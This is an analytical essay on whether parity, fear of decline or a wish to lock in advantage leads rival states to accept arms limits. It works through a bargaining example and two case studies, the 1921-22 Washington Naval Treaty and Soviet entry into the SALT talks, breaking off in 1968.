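# Parity, fear of falling behind, and when rival powers accept arms limits

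## What parity means and why it might decide whether rivals talk

Arms control is military cooperation between states that might one day fight each other. The usual definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 gave it three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its violence if it comes, and to cut the cost of preparing for it. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only a little more common than wars between states.

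Arms control agreements are rare, given what arming costs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), points out that two rivals could in principle negotiate the same result an arms race would produce and save the money, but mostly they don't. One long-standing explanation is the rivals' relative strength. Different writers have argued that governments accept limits when they are losing the race, winning it or running about level. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where the United States and China compete and where some forecasters expect a gap in computing power to decide which government asks for a treaty.

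### Three answers

On one view, rivals accept limits only when they are roughly equal. Morriss (1990), in *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987*, a master's thesis, argues that parity was the necessary condition for Moscow to conclude meaningful agreements, and that a Soviet leadership that felt inferior would negotiate while it built up its forces. One reason is that negotiators trade concession for concession and reject unequal ones. As the strategist Lawrence Freedman remarks, parity therefore seemed to have to exist before anyone could create it. Domestic politics can also make parity a condition for agreement. SALT I, the first pair of US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms (1972), allowed Moscow the larger number of strategic weapons. Senator Henry Jackson and other critics then added to Congress's resolution a request that no future treaty hold American intercontinental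 forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. According to Wheeler (2012), in *Nuclear Parity with China?*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, the request in effect became a mandate.

Another view is that fear of decline leads states to seek limits. A state that is behind and sees the gap widening has the most to lose from further competition, so it asks for limits while it still has something to trade. American advocates of negotiating from strength rely on this reasoning when they argue that building weapons gets the other side to negotiate, and Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, makes a current case for gaining such leverage over Russia and China. Wheeler holds that America's proven ability to win an arms race, once it chose to run one, pushed Soviet leaders towards arms control. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* objects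 that proponents of such claims pick a successful negotiation, look back for earlier spending, and call that spending the cause. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the evidence is weak, and the mechanism may still be real.

The state that is ahead may want a treaty to lock in its lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) calls this arms control for "advantage" and treats it as a purpose in its own right, alongside disarmament and stability. The leading side seeks limits that bind its rival more tightly than itself, or tries to postpone a competition until conditions suit it better. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) gives an example from the 1950s and 1960s, when Washington proposed that both superpowers scrap their obsolescent bombers. The United States had more of them and would have destroyed more, but its relative advantage would have grown.

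The last two answers can both be true. A treaty needs both sides to sign, and an unequal one might suit both a leader that wants to stop paying for its lead and a follower that wants to stop falling behind. Only the parity answer rules out such a treaty.

### What the two sides count

Parity means rough equality in the forces or capabilities that the two sides themselves consider decisive. What they consider decisive matters because forces can be equal in one respect and very unequal in another. Morriss defines parity as "approximate equivalence between military forces" and distinguishes regional from strategic balances, nuclear from conventional ones, and quantity from quality, then adds a general parity of everything taken together.

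Different measures of parity can give very different results. Under SALT I the Nixon administration accepted lower numbers because it trusted in better technology: more accurate missiles, modern bombers, missiles on submarines, and MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target). A discussion in the Congressional Record for 1974 describes the Soviet Union as ahead in missile launchers and total explosive power, but not yet in deliverable warheads. Washington used the phrase "essential equivalence" to mean that the two forces could differ as long as the differences did not all favour Moscow. Even a perfect nuclear balance would have left some Americans feeling outmatched, because the United States had wanted nuclear superiority partly to offset the larger conventional forces it believed the Soviet Union had in Europe.

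By 1978 the phrase had four official conditions. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that Soviet nuclear forces must not become usable for coercion, that the balance must stay stable in a crisis, that American advantages must offset any Soviet ones, and that American forces must neither be nor seem inferior. None of these conditions specifies a number, and the last depends partly on what other people believe.

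Parity can be measured in so many ways that a historian can find a measure by which almost any two signatories were equal. This makes it hard to test whether parity leads rivals to accept limits. The only protection is to use the measure the two governments were arguing over before they signed. But some critics of arms control hold that treaties merely ratify whatever balance already exists. If they are right, equal limits in a treaty show that the parties were equal, but not why they signed.

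### Level and trend, talking and signing

The level of a competition is who is ahead now, and the trend is who each side expects to be ahead if it continues. Governments often worry more about the trend. In 1956 the United States held a clear nuclear lead, but its classified strategy already referred to "the coming of nuclear parity" with the Soviet Union. An official who looked only at the level would have seen no reason to bargain, but the trend might have been a reason to trade the lead before it disappeared.

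In *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Jones)*, a 1978 paper on SALT II, the follow-on treaty then under negotiation, Jones told Brown that the chiefs' concerns stemmed "primarily from past and projected force trends". By their account, between 1972 and 1977 the Soviet Union had deployed four new land-based intercontinental missile systems and had five more in development, while the United States had stopped buying its Minuteman III missile, twice slowed work on a successor and cancelled the B-1 bomber. The chiefs agreed that Brown's four conditions would preserve equivalence, but doubted whether the conditions would still hold in the 1980s. The memorandum also requested new weapons, so the chiefs had an obvious interest in a gloomy forecast. But they did not ask Brown to abandon the treaty. They judged that the emerging agreement generally gave both sides the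 right to maintain stability, and they wanted the United States to use that right.

Opening talks and accepting limits are also separate outcomes. Morriss sorts Soviet behaviour into four grades: staying away, negotiating with no intention of agreeing, negotiating in earnest, and concluding an agreement. A state that negotiates with no intention of agreeing may be buying time to catch up or courting foreign opinion, so whether and when a state joined talks is weak evidence of its readiness to accept limits. A state that seems reluctant may also want limits more than it shows. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that officials who look too eager for arms control may convince the other side that it can extract concessions in other disputes, which gives a government that badly wants limits a reason to hide it.

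### A worked example

Suppose that state A holds 60 points of power out of 100 and state B holds 40. Both expect an arms race to end at 70 to 30, and each expects to lose 5 points by racing. Racing is then worth 70 − 5 = 65 to A and 30 − 5 = 25 to B. A will accept any agreement that gives it at least 65, and B will accept any that leaves it at least 25, which means no more than 75 for A. Both sides therefore prefer any agreement that gives A between 65 and 75 to the race. The reasoning follows Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which argues that because both sides lose something by fighting, there is a range of settlements they both prefer to war. Here the losses come from an arms race.

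The simplest treaty is a freeze, which holds both sides at or near what they already have. A refuses a freeze at 60 to 40 because it expects racing to gain it 10 points and use up only 5, leaving it five points better off. If racing instead uses up 15 points on each side, it is worth 55 to A and 15 to B, and the range of divisions both would accept widens to include the freeze.

| | Race costs each side 5 | Race costs each side 15 |
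|---|---|---|
| Value of racing to A | 65 | 55 |
| Value of racing to B | 25 | 15 |
| Agreements both prefer (A's share) | 65 to 75 | 55 to 85 |
| Freeze at 60 to 40 | A refuses | Both accept |
| Equal split at 50 to 50 | A refuses | A refuses |

The equal split fails in both columns. A would accept it only if the race cost A at least 20 points. When racing costs little, a ratio treaty, which fixes the relative size of the two forces, does work at about 70 to 30. B would give up 10 of its 40 points but still be better off than if it raced. A's desire for superiority doesn't prevent a deal either. Coe and Vaynman argue that even believers in nuclear superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost, so the belief alone cannot explain why deals fail.

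The expected trend matters as much as the current balance. If A still starts at 60 and the cost of racing is still 5, but both sides expect the race to end at 50 to 50, racing is worth 45 to each. Acceptable agreements then give A between 45 and 55. The freeze fails again, this time because B would refuse to stay at 40 when it could get 45 by racing. A would accept an equal split despite being well ahead now, because 50 is better than the 45 it expects from racing.

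So the arithmetic doesn't make 50 to 50 special, though equality has one practical advantage. When two rivals are level and expect to stay level, a freeze, an equal split and the expected result of the race all give the same division, so there is much less to haggle over. But rivals at 60 to 40 who expect to stay there could also agree on a freeze, since the bargaining range for the stronger side's share would then run from 55 to 65. In both cases, a freeze is possible because the balance is steady.

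### What can still block a deal

Most obviously, the two sides may disagree about the trend. Suppose A still expects a race to end 70 to 30 in its favor, while B is confident of catching up and expects 55 to 45. If racing costs each side 5, A will insist on at least 65 and B will concede no more than 60, so no treaty satisfies both. In general, no deal is possible when the gap between two optimistic forecasts (15 points here) exceeds the combined cost of racing (10 points). If each side instead fears that it would do badly in the race, the range of acceptable deals grows. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that differing forecasts can even help when each government believes the agreement will work to its own advantage in the long run.

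Well-informed governments may disagree so much because they face several kinds of uncertainty. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists several sources, including poor intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation. The costs of a race are also uncertain. In Kydd's model in *Arms races and arms control* (2000), arms races arise when two states have a conflict of interest and it is unclear whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher spending. B may say that the race will cost it 5 points when the true figure is 15, and A may have no way to learn the truth except by racing.

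Another obstacle is weak verification, which means the sides can't reliably check whether the other is keeping the agreement. A treaty at 70 to 30 gives B its 30 only if A obeys it. If A could secretly push the balance to 78 to 22, B would do better to race for its 25. Inspections might solve this, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit.

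A state can break out of a treaty without secrecy by complying for years, then leaving and building faster than its rival can respond. The Joint Chiefs singled out this Soviet "breakout" potential in 1978 and warned against judging the balance by counts of destructive power alone. A state that can afford it can guard against breakout by keeping its own factories and laboratories ready. Wheeler argues that American planners found parity acceptable because this hedge let them expand their forces quickly if Moscow cheated or left. A poorer state may have no such hedge, in which case it should demand better terms than the simple arithmetic implies.

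The example also makes assumptions that don't hold in real cases. It puts all military power on a single scale, treats one side's gain as the other's loss, and measures costs in the same points. It treats each government as one person who cares only about the average result. Real leaders have domestic audiences, and a politically weak one may sign a poor treaty for the credit it brings at home. The example also leaves out war. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), states can limit their arms only as far as the risk of attack allows. It leaves out any danger that the race itself poses to both sides, which would act as a further cost and widen the range. And it has only two players. With three, parity may be impossible to define. In a passage quoted by Wheeler, the Royal United Services Institute points out that Russia might claim equality with all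 of NATO's nuclear powers together while the United States claimed it against Russia and China combined.

### What would count as evidence

The strict parity answer is the easiest to refute, because one negotiated treaty between plainly unequal rivals would refute it, provided the weaker one was free to refuse. Terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as the Treaty of Versailles, don't count, though Vaynman's 225 agreements include them. A looser version, that parity merely helps, would gain support if talks between unequal rivals kept stalling and then succeeded soon after the gap closed, while the trend and the cost of racing stayed much the same.

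The best evidence for the claim about the trailing side would be internal papers in which its officials forecast further decline and recommend limits for that reason, followed by their country signing terms that left it behind. A trailing state that expected to fall further back and still refused reasonable terms would count against the claim. The claim about the leading side needs similar papers showing that its officials valued a treaty because it would preserve their lead. Cases in which a confident leading state rejected limits because it expected to pull further ahead, as A does in the first column of the table, would count against that claim.

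All three answers may also focus on the wrong cause. *To Arms Control or Not* compares the Cold War, with its decades of arms diplomacy, to the nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, which had none. It concludes that the difference lay in how closely each pair of rivals tied the arms competition to the rest of their diplomacy, and that how they measured their forces against each other explained little. This is weaker evidence against the parity answer than it seems, because the study uses "force equivalence" to mean a target that each side sets itself (Britain's was a navy equal to the next two combined), not equality. The study also rests on only two cases, which its author chose because they differed so sharply.

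## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1921–1922

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, also called the Five-Power Treaty. It limited their fleets of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battle cruisers. Japan was allowed three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan had fought on the winning side in the First World War and its government could have refused these unequal terms, so the treaty is a fair test of the claim that rivals accept limits only when they are roughly equal.

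### The fleets in 1921

In November 1918 the Royal Navy had nearly as many ships afloat, and nearly as much tonnage, as all the other major fleets combined, according to Erik Goldstein in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), a collection of essays by historians. But Britain had laid down no new capital ships since 1916. At the end of the war it also cancelled three already under construction, hoping that the United States would slow down too, but the United States did not.

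The American programme dated from 1916 and consisted of 156 vessels, 16 of them capital ships. The war delayed the capital ships because the navy needed destroyers to escort convoys. Thomas Buckley reports in the same collection that by the autumn of 1921 one of the 16 was complete and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 per cent finished. All 16 together would have given the United States the most modern and powerful battle fleet in the world. Japan responded with its "eight-eight" programme of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers.

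The American plan of November 1921, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), gives the balance ship by ship. So does the text of the treaty, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States. The totals for completed ships below are sums of the figures in these two documents. The British total includes a few old ships that had already been sent for scrapping.

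| Capital ships, late 1921 | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 41 (about 1,000,000 tons) | 33 (about 730,000 tons) | 20 (about 460,000 tons) |
| Building, or with money or material committed | 4 (172,000 tons) | 15 (618,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Planned only | none | none | 8 |

In completed ships, the United States had roughly 73 per cent of Britain's tonnage, and Japan had 63 per cent of America's. Adding the unfinished ships in the second row puts the United States first with about 1.35 million tons, ahead of Britain with 1.2 million and Japan with 750,000. The American lead over Britain therefore depended on Congress paying to finish the ships.

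Forecasts for 1928 put the three navies near parity in total tonnage but Britain third in modern ships. Buckley gives an estimate that, if all three countries had completed their programmes, the total tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan would have been in the ratio 10 to 11 to 9. The British Admiralty counted only modern ships, those designed after the battle of Jutland in 1916, and expected the United States to have 24 of them by 1928, Japan 16 and Britain 13.

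### Why each government wanted a way out

British ministers remembered the naval race with Germany and the war that followed it. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, told his defence committee in December 1920 that a decision to build against the United States would be the biggest since 1914, and conceivably bigger than the one made then. Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt, and even the Admiralty's projections showed that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out race. Admiral Jellicoe, who toured the empire in 1919 to survey its naval needs, wanted 16 capital ships in the Pacific alone, at a running cost of £14 million a year. Still, the cabinet was not ready to give in, and in March 1921 it found the money to begin four giant battle cruisers. John H. Maurer, the naval historian who co-edited the collection, quotes Lloyd George telling friends he would "pawn his shirt"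 before he let America dominate the seas.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had designed Japan's eight-eight programme, told a parliamentary budget subcommittee in February 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". Japan was sliding into a postwar recession, and Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, writes that Kato knew a continued race would mean financial ruin and was hoping for a convenient occasion to stop. The 10-to-9 ratio projected for 1928 did not tempt him because Japan could reach nine-tenths of American strength only by completing a programme he thought it could not afford.

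The United States had come out of the war as a creditor and could afford its ships. It had already spent over $330 million on the 15 unfinished ships. But voters wanted lower taxes, and Senator William Borah had attached to the navy bill a resolution calling on all three powers to halve their building programmes. President Warren Harding's new administration seriously doubted that Congress would vote the money to finish the hulls, let alone for the smaller warships and bases that a larger battle fleet would need.

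A few people in London guessed this. Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office thought that America would have a fleet only on paper unless the Middle West came to support naval power. But the British ambassador was sending home alarming reports. One described a newspaper article that urged the United States to wait three years, overtake the Royal Navy and only then negotiate. He suspected that the article reflected Harding's views.

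Each of the three governments privately expected to do badly out of an arms race because it lacked either money or votes, and that left plenty of room for a deal.

### Hughes's offer

Few people expected deep cuts. The admirals of all three navies assumed that any agreement would let the United States finish its 1916 programme and the others build in proportion. Maurer calls this a "managed build-up" and thinks it was the more likely outcome. But on 12 November 1921, the opening day of the conference, the American secretary of state Charles Evans Hughes proposed that all three navies stop building at once, and he read out the names of the ships they should destroy.

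Nobody would build a capital ship for ten years. The United States would scrap its 15 unfinished ships and 15 old ones, a total of 845,740 tons according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. Britain would drop its four planned battle cruisers and scrap 19 older ships, and Japan would give up the unfinished part of the eight-eight programme and ten old ships. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships in all, excluding the four British battle cruisers because they existed only on paper. Together, the three navies would lose almost 1.9 million tons of ships built or under construction.

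The ratio came from the way Hughes measured strength. The principle stated in Harding and Hughes is that existing strength should include the construction already done on unfinished ships, so a half-built American battleship counted toward American strength even though Hughes was offering to scrap it. Japan had 63 per cent of American strength if only completed ships were counted, and 56 per cent if every unfinished ship was counted as complete. Hughes proposed 60 per cent. The same method helped the United States far more against Britain, because it let the United States claim equality with only 73 per cent of Britain's completed tonnage.

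Harding could benefit from the offer even if Britain and Japan refused it. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, wrote in his diary that the president felt strongly about getting his six battle cruisers built, and that he himself did not expect either country to accept. If they refused, they would be blamed and Congress would be more likely to pay for the ships. If they accepted, the United States would gain naval equality with Britain in exchange for ships it might never have finished. Buckley credits Harding and Hughes with turning a programme that neither Congress nor the public wanted into a diplomatic asset.

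### Seventy per cent or sixty

Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American figure, a number that came from war planning. In October 1920 Tokyo had obtained a copy of an American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. The Japanese naval staff concluded from this and other intelligence that the US Navy would need a superiority of at least three to two to bring its main fleet into the western Pacific and cut off Japan's trade. A ratio of 10 to 7 would give the Americans 1.43 ships for each Japanese one, just under the threshold of 1.5, while 10 to 6 would give them 1.67. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation and no relation of the minister, believed that American planners had made the same calculation and insisted on 60 per cent because of it.

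The minister headed the delegation. A navy committee had told him in July that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 per cent, but he had ignored it to leave himself free to negotiate. By Asada's account, he decided as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had no choice but to accept the plan. He was less concerned about the exact ratio than about whether the United States would build up its bases in the Philippines and Guam, because an American fleet would need somewhere to refuel and repair after crossing the Pacific.

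He got his way on the bases. Under Article XIX the three powers froze their fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians for the United States, but not Hawaii. For Britain it covered Hong Kong and island possessions east of 110 degrees longitude, which left Singapore free. Japan accepted the same freeze in Formosa, the Kuriles and several smaller island groups, but not in its home islands. Washington and London gave up little, because neither wanted to pay for big bases in the region. The military value to Japan was large, and Maurer judges that the exchange gave it naval dominance in the western Pacific.

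Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship with 16-inch guns that Hughes had put on the scrap list and that Japanese yards were hurrying to finish. To offset it, the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones, and both countries scrapped older vessels in return.

American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, as Herbert Yardley, who ran the codebreaking office, described in a 1931 book. In late November Tokyo instructed Kato to try for 65 per cent and, if necessary, settle for 60 with a freeze on Pacific bases. Hughes could therefore hold out for 60, knowing that Japan would accept it. This probably helped to fix the ratio, but it does not explain why Japan wanted an agreement at all, since Kato had made up his mind on the first day.

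The French delegation wanted as many battleships as Japan and more than Italy, but France had no building programme to bargain with and gave way. In return it refused any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Hughes had wanted the 5:5:3 ratio to apply to these as well. Britain privately wanted more cruisers and let France take the blame. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a navy could have.

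| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons Hughes asked each to scrap | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 | none yet | none yet |
| Capital ships kept after all exchanges (tons) | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 | 221,170 | 182,800 |
| Limit when replacing them (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

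The treaty did not provide for inspections. They were hardly necessary for capital ships because, as Coe and Vaynman note, spies could check compliance.

The bargain also covered more than the naval ratio. The United States insisted on ending the 1902 alliance between Britain and Japan, and a separate Four-Power Treaty replaced it with a promise to consult. Under a Nine-Power Treaty, Japan and the other signatories agreed to equal trading rights in China. Japan also returned political control of Shantung province to China and promised to withdraw its troops from Siberia. Kato wanted better relations with Washington for their own sake, and a Japanese government that cared only about the balance of fleets might have found the whole package harder to accept.

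### The two Katos

Kato Tomosaburo had concluded from the First World War that victory depended on industry and commerce, and that no fleet could make up for the lack of them. He therefore believed Japan should keep a peacetime navy in proportion to its national strength and use diplomacy to avoid war with the United States.

Kato Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from the same American industrial power. He argued that the United States could manage with a modest peacetime fleet because it could turn its wealth into warships soon after a war began, whereas Japan could not and needed its ships beforehand. This is the breakout problem from the poorer side's perspective. But it is a weak argument for having no treaty, because without one the Americans could put their shipyards to work in peacetime as well.

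Kato Kanji also believed that a sovereign nation was entitled to full equality, so 70 per cent was already a concession, and he saw the proposal as Anglo-American oppression. The minister cabled Tokyo that such coercion was a fantasy. Kato Kanji wired his dissent to the naval staff behind the minister's back, but the minister had already secured the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, the navy's most revered figure. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, a witness saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

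Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo overruled his subordinates without persuading them, and Asada thinks this is why the decision never gained lasting support in the navy. The cuts that followed weakened support further. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923. By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the naval staff, and a new national defence policy, approved in February 1923, named the United States as the most likely enemy and called a clash with it inevitable.

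### How long the ratio lasted

Limits on battleships shifted the competition to cruisers. Japan and Britain both began large cruiser programmes in the 1920s, while Congress was slow to pay for American ones. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. This time the United States did not have many half-built ships to give up in exchange for concessions.

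At Geneva the Japanese delegates worked out a compromise with the British of 65 per cent for cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, which would have given Japan 68.7 per cent overall. The navy ministry in Tokyo rejected it because it fell short of 70 per cent. The dispute never became an open clash with the Americans, because Britain and the United States quarrelled first over how many cruisers Britain needed, and the conference broke up.

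Some in the Japanese navy still supported the treaty. In 1928 an official committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo advised that keeping Britain and the United States bound to the battleship ratio benefited Japan, since Japan was so much weaker in an all-out contest. The same committee called 70 per cent in other warships "absolutely necessary". The two positions were consistent, because Japan had accepted 60 per cent in battleships in exchange for the freeze on bases, and nobody was offering a similar concession for a lower ratio in cruisers.

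By the time of the London conference in 1930, Japan already had 74 per cent of American tonnage in these smaller classes, and over 80 per cent in heavy cruisers, so the United States was asking the weaker side to accept a lower ratio than it already had. The compromise gave Japan 69.75 per cent overall. In heavy cruisers the treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent, but the actual ratio would stay above 70 until 1936 because the United States agreed to delay three of its ships. Each country was allowed 52,700 tons of submarines, though the Japanese navy had wanted 78,000. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted these terms over the furious objections of Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, and was fatally wounded by a gunman that November.

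Japan's navy told the emperor that it would oppose any extension of the London treaty beyond 1936. Starting in 1933, a navy minister hostile to limits forced out the senior officers who had supported them. By 1935 Japan had renounced the Washington treaty, and in 1936 it walked out of a second London conference.

The battleship ratio lasted about fourteen years. Japan's dissatisfaction with an inferior position only partly explains its end. Maurer blames the Depression, the army's fear of Chinese nationalism and the war in China that followed, all of which would have strained an equal treaty too. Buckley blames later American leaders for treating 5:5:3 as a magic formula and neglecting the political agreements that had made it acceptable. Within Japan, the ratio gave opponents of the treaty a grievance that every officer understood, and Admiral Saito Makoto, prime minister in 1933, traced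 the navy's turmoil to Kato Kanji's hatred of the Washington settlement. American building had also fallen short of what Japan expected. Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 per cent when he expected the United States to outbuild Japan. After several years in which Congress funded few new ships, it was much harder to argue that Japan should accept less than it could get by competing.

### Cost, public opinion and the three answers

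Some writers think the balance of forces hardly mattered. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz argues that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because none of the three countries would have spent heavily on battleships in the 1920s anyway. Public opinion certainly helped the treaty, and only one American senator voted against it. Maurer replies that people at the time did not think the result was inevitable. Two British attempts to get a naval agreement in 1919 had failed, the cabinet had voted money for new ships, and Lloyd George thought so little of the conference's chances that he stayed at home. Maurer's argument is stronger. Berkowitz may be right that Congress would have underfunded the American programme, but the British and Japanese governments could not count on that in 1921. In any case, all three governments wanted to save money, which explains why each wanted some treaty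 but not why Britain settled for equality and Japan for 60 per cent.

Strict parity does not explain Japan's case unless parity is redefined, and there is some reason to redefine it. Japan needed to win only near home, and an American admiral told its delegates in 1927 that even 50 per cent would practically give them parity in their own waters. With the American bases frozen, 60 per cent may have amounted to equality where a war would have been fought. But Japan's naval staff measured their battleships against the whole American fleet, and they wanted 70 per cent and did not get it.

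Parity between Britain and the United States was real, but negotiated. At Paris in 1919, Lloyd George tried and failed to secure an agreement that would preserve British supremacy. The 1921 deal became possible when Britain conceded equality in battleships, even though it was still well ahead in completed ships. By then American shipbuilding was two years further along, and British ministers no longer believed they could afford to stay ahead.

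Fear of falling behind could explain why both Britain and Japan accepted limits, and the evidence for Japan is unusually direct. The responsible minister said in 1919 that Japan could not keep up, looked for a way to stop, and then signed terms that left it behind.

The American side is harder to classify. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats the 10-to-6 ratio as an advantage that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan, and Hughes did hold Japan to a lower level than it might have reached by building. But Harding was not sure of the American lead. He wanted the battle cruisers, and his admirals wanted the entire 1916 programme. If he had been confident of getting the money, he could have followed the advice in that newspaper article and built first. Instead, he traded the ships away while other governments still believed that he might finish them.

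## Why the Soviet Union agreed to strategic arms talks, 1964–1969

At the start of 1964, the Soviet Union had only a fifth as many long-range nuclear missiles as the United States, but it was about to build many more. Japan, by contrast, had signed the Washington treaty with a battle fleet about three-fifths the size of America's and little hope of catching up. For over four years, Soviet leaders put off American proposals for arms limits. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin agreed to negotiate in June 1968, when the Soviet Union was catching up fast in land-based missiles. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

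Many historians conclude that Moscow waited for parity before agreeing to talks. The timing fits this explanation, but much else changed in the same years, and there is little direct evidence of Soviet motives.

### The freeze of 1964 and the missile counts

On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that neither country build a major anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down incoming missiles, and put the cost of one at $15 billion or more. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the story from Dobrynin's memoirs. Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation at the START talks, recalls that Moscow disliked the idea. It had already begun building an ABM system around the capital, and Soviet doctrine treated defence as moral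 and offence as immoral.

Five days after the lunch, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the two countries explore a verified freeze on strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. The Soviet Union turned that down too. At the end of 1963 it had 152 ICBMs and SLBMs (long-range ballistic missiles launched from land and from submarines), while the United States had 757. According to the CIA's intelligence estimate *NIE 11-8-64* (1964), Soviet missile deployment had paused in 1962–1963 while research sped up, and had only recently resumed with improved ICBMs. A freeze would have stopped these new missiles just as they began to arrive and left the Soviet Union far behind. State B in the earlier example refuses a freeze for the same reason when both sides expect the arms race to end in parity.

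The year-end counts below come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*. The percentages are ratios of their totals, and the warhead column includes weapons carried by bombers.

| End of year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US SLBMs | Soviet SLBMs | Soviet missiles as % of US | Soviet warheads as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 320 | 72 | 21 | 17 |
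| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 384 | 75 | 24 | 18 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 560 | 78 | 26 | 19 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 656 | 87 | 46 | 25 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 656 | 138 | 61 | 31 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 656 | 221 | 75 | 36 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 656 | 317 | 98 | 42 |

Norris and Cochran relied mostly on American government data and describe the Soviet figures as more tentative than the American ones. Other counts differ, but too little to affect the trend. Morriss lists 850 Soviet ICBMs in 1968, and NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear Strength Compared* (1970) reported that the Institute for Strategic Studies in London counted 1,300 in September 1970, 246 more than the American total.

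### Glassboro

Washington tried again in December 1966. On 21 January 1967 Johnson wrote to Kosygin proposing discussions to "curb the strategic arms race", and on 27 February Kosygin replied that his government was "prepared to continue the exchange of views". *Editorial Note*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, gives both letters. Johnson announced the reply at a press conference on 2 March. *Kosygin Opens a Door*, an American press commentary, called the reply cautious but welcomed it after recent Soviet statements against an ABM freeze. No meeting took place in the next three months.

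Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967, two weeks after the Six-Day War. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* summarises their discussion of arms. Johnson wanted to announce talks on ABMs. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons caused far more world tension than ABMs. Over lunch the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on both, and Kosygin said he could agree if the Americans would consider "the entire complex of the arms race in offensive and defensive weapons".

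The two sides were not far apart on the agenda. But Kosygin was still angry about a speech in which McNamara had said offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and complained of a commercial approach to the problem. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he found it irresponsible and immoral to abandon defensive weapons in favour of offensive ones.

On the second day Kosygin said that any discussion of smaller military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War continued. Johnson asked more than once when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin offered to return with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw little prospect of success until the two governments had dealt with Vietnam and the Middle East. Eight months later the National Security Council was still discussing what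 Kosygin had agreed to.

Kosygin may have brought up offensive weapons to stall, but limiting them was also a sensible demand from the side that had far fewer. A treaty on ABMs alone would have taken away the Soviet Union's defences and left America's lead in missiles untouched.

In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited ABM system called Sentinel. In the same speech he warned of the "mad momentum" of the arms race and called again for talks.

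### Acceptance, invasion and delay

The next attempt to start talks was tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and other states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. On 2 May 1968 Johnson proposed that the two governments announce missile talks during the United Nations debate on the treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these letters, Kosygin replied on 21 June that Moscow attached "great importance" to restraint and hoped for a more concrete exchange of views "before long". Johnson wrote back the next day suggesting that they announce the talks on 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June.

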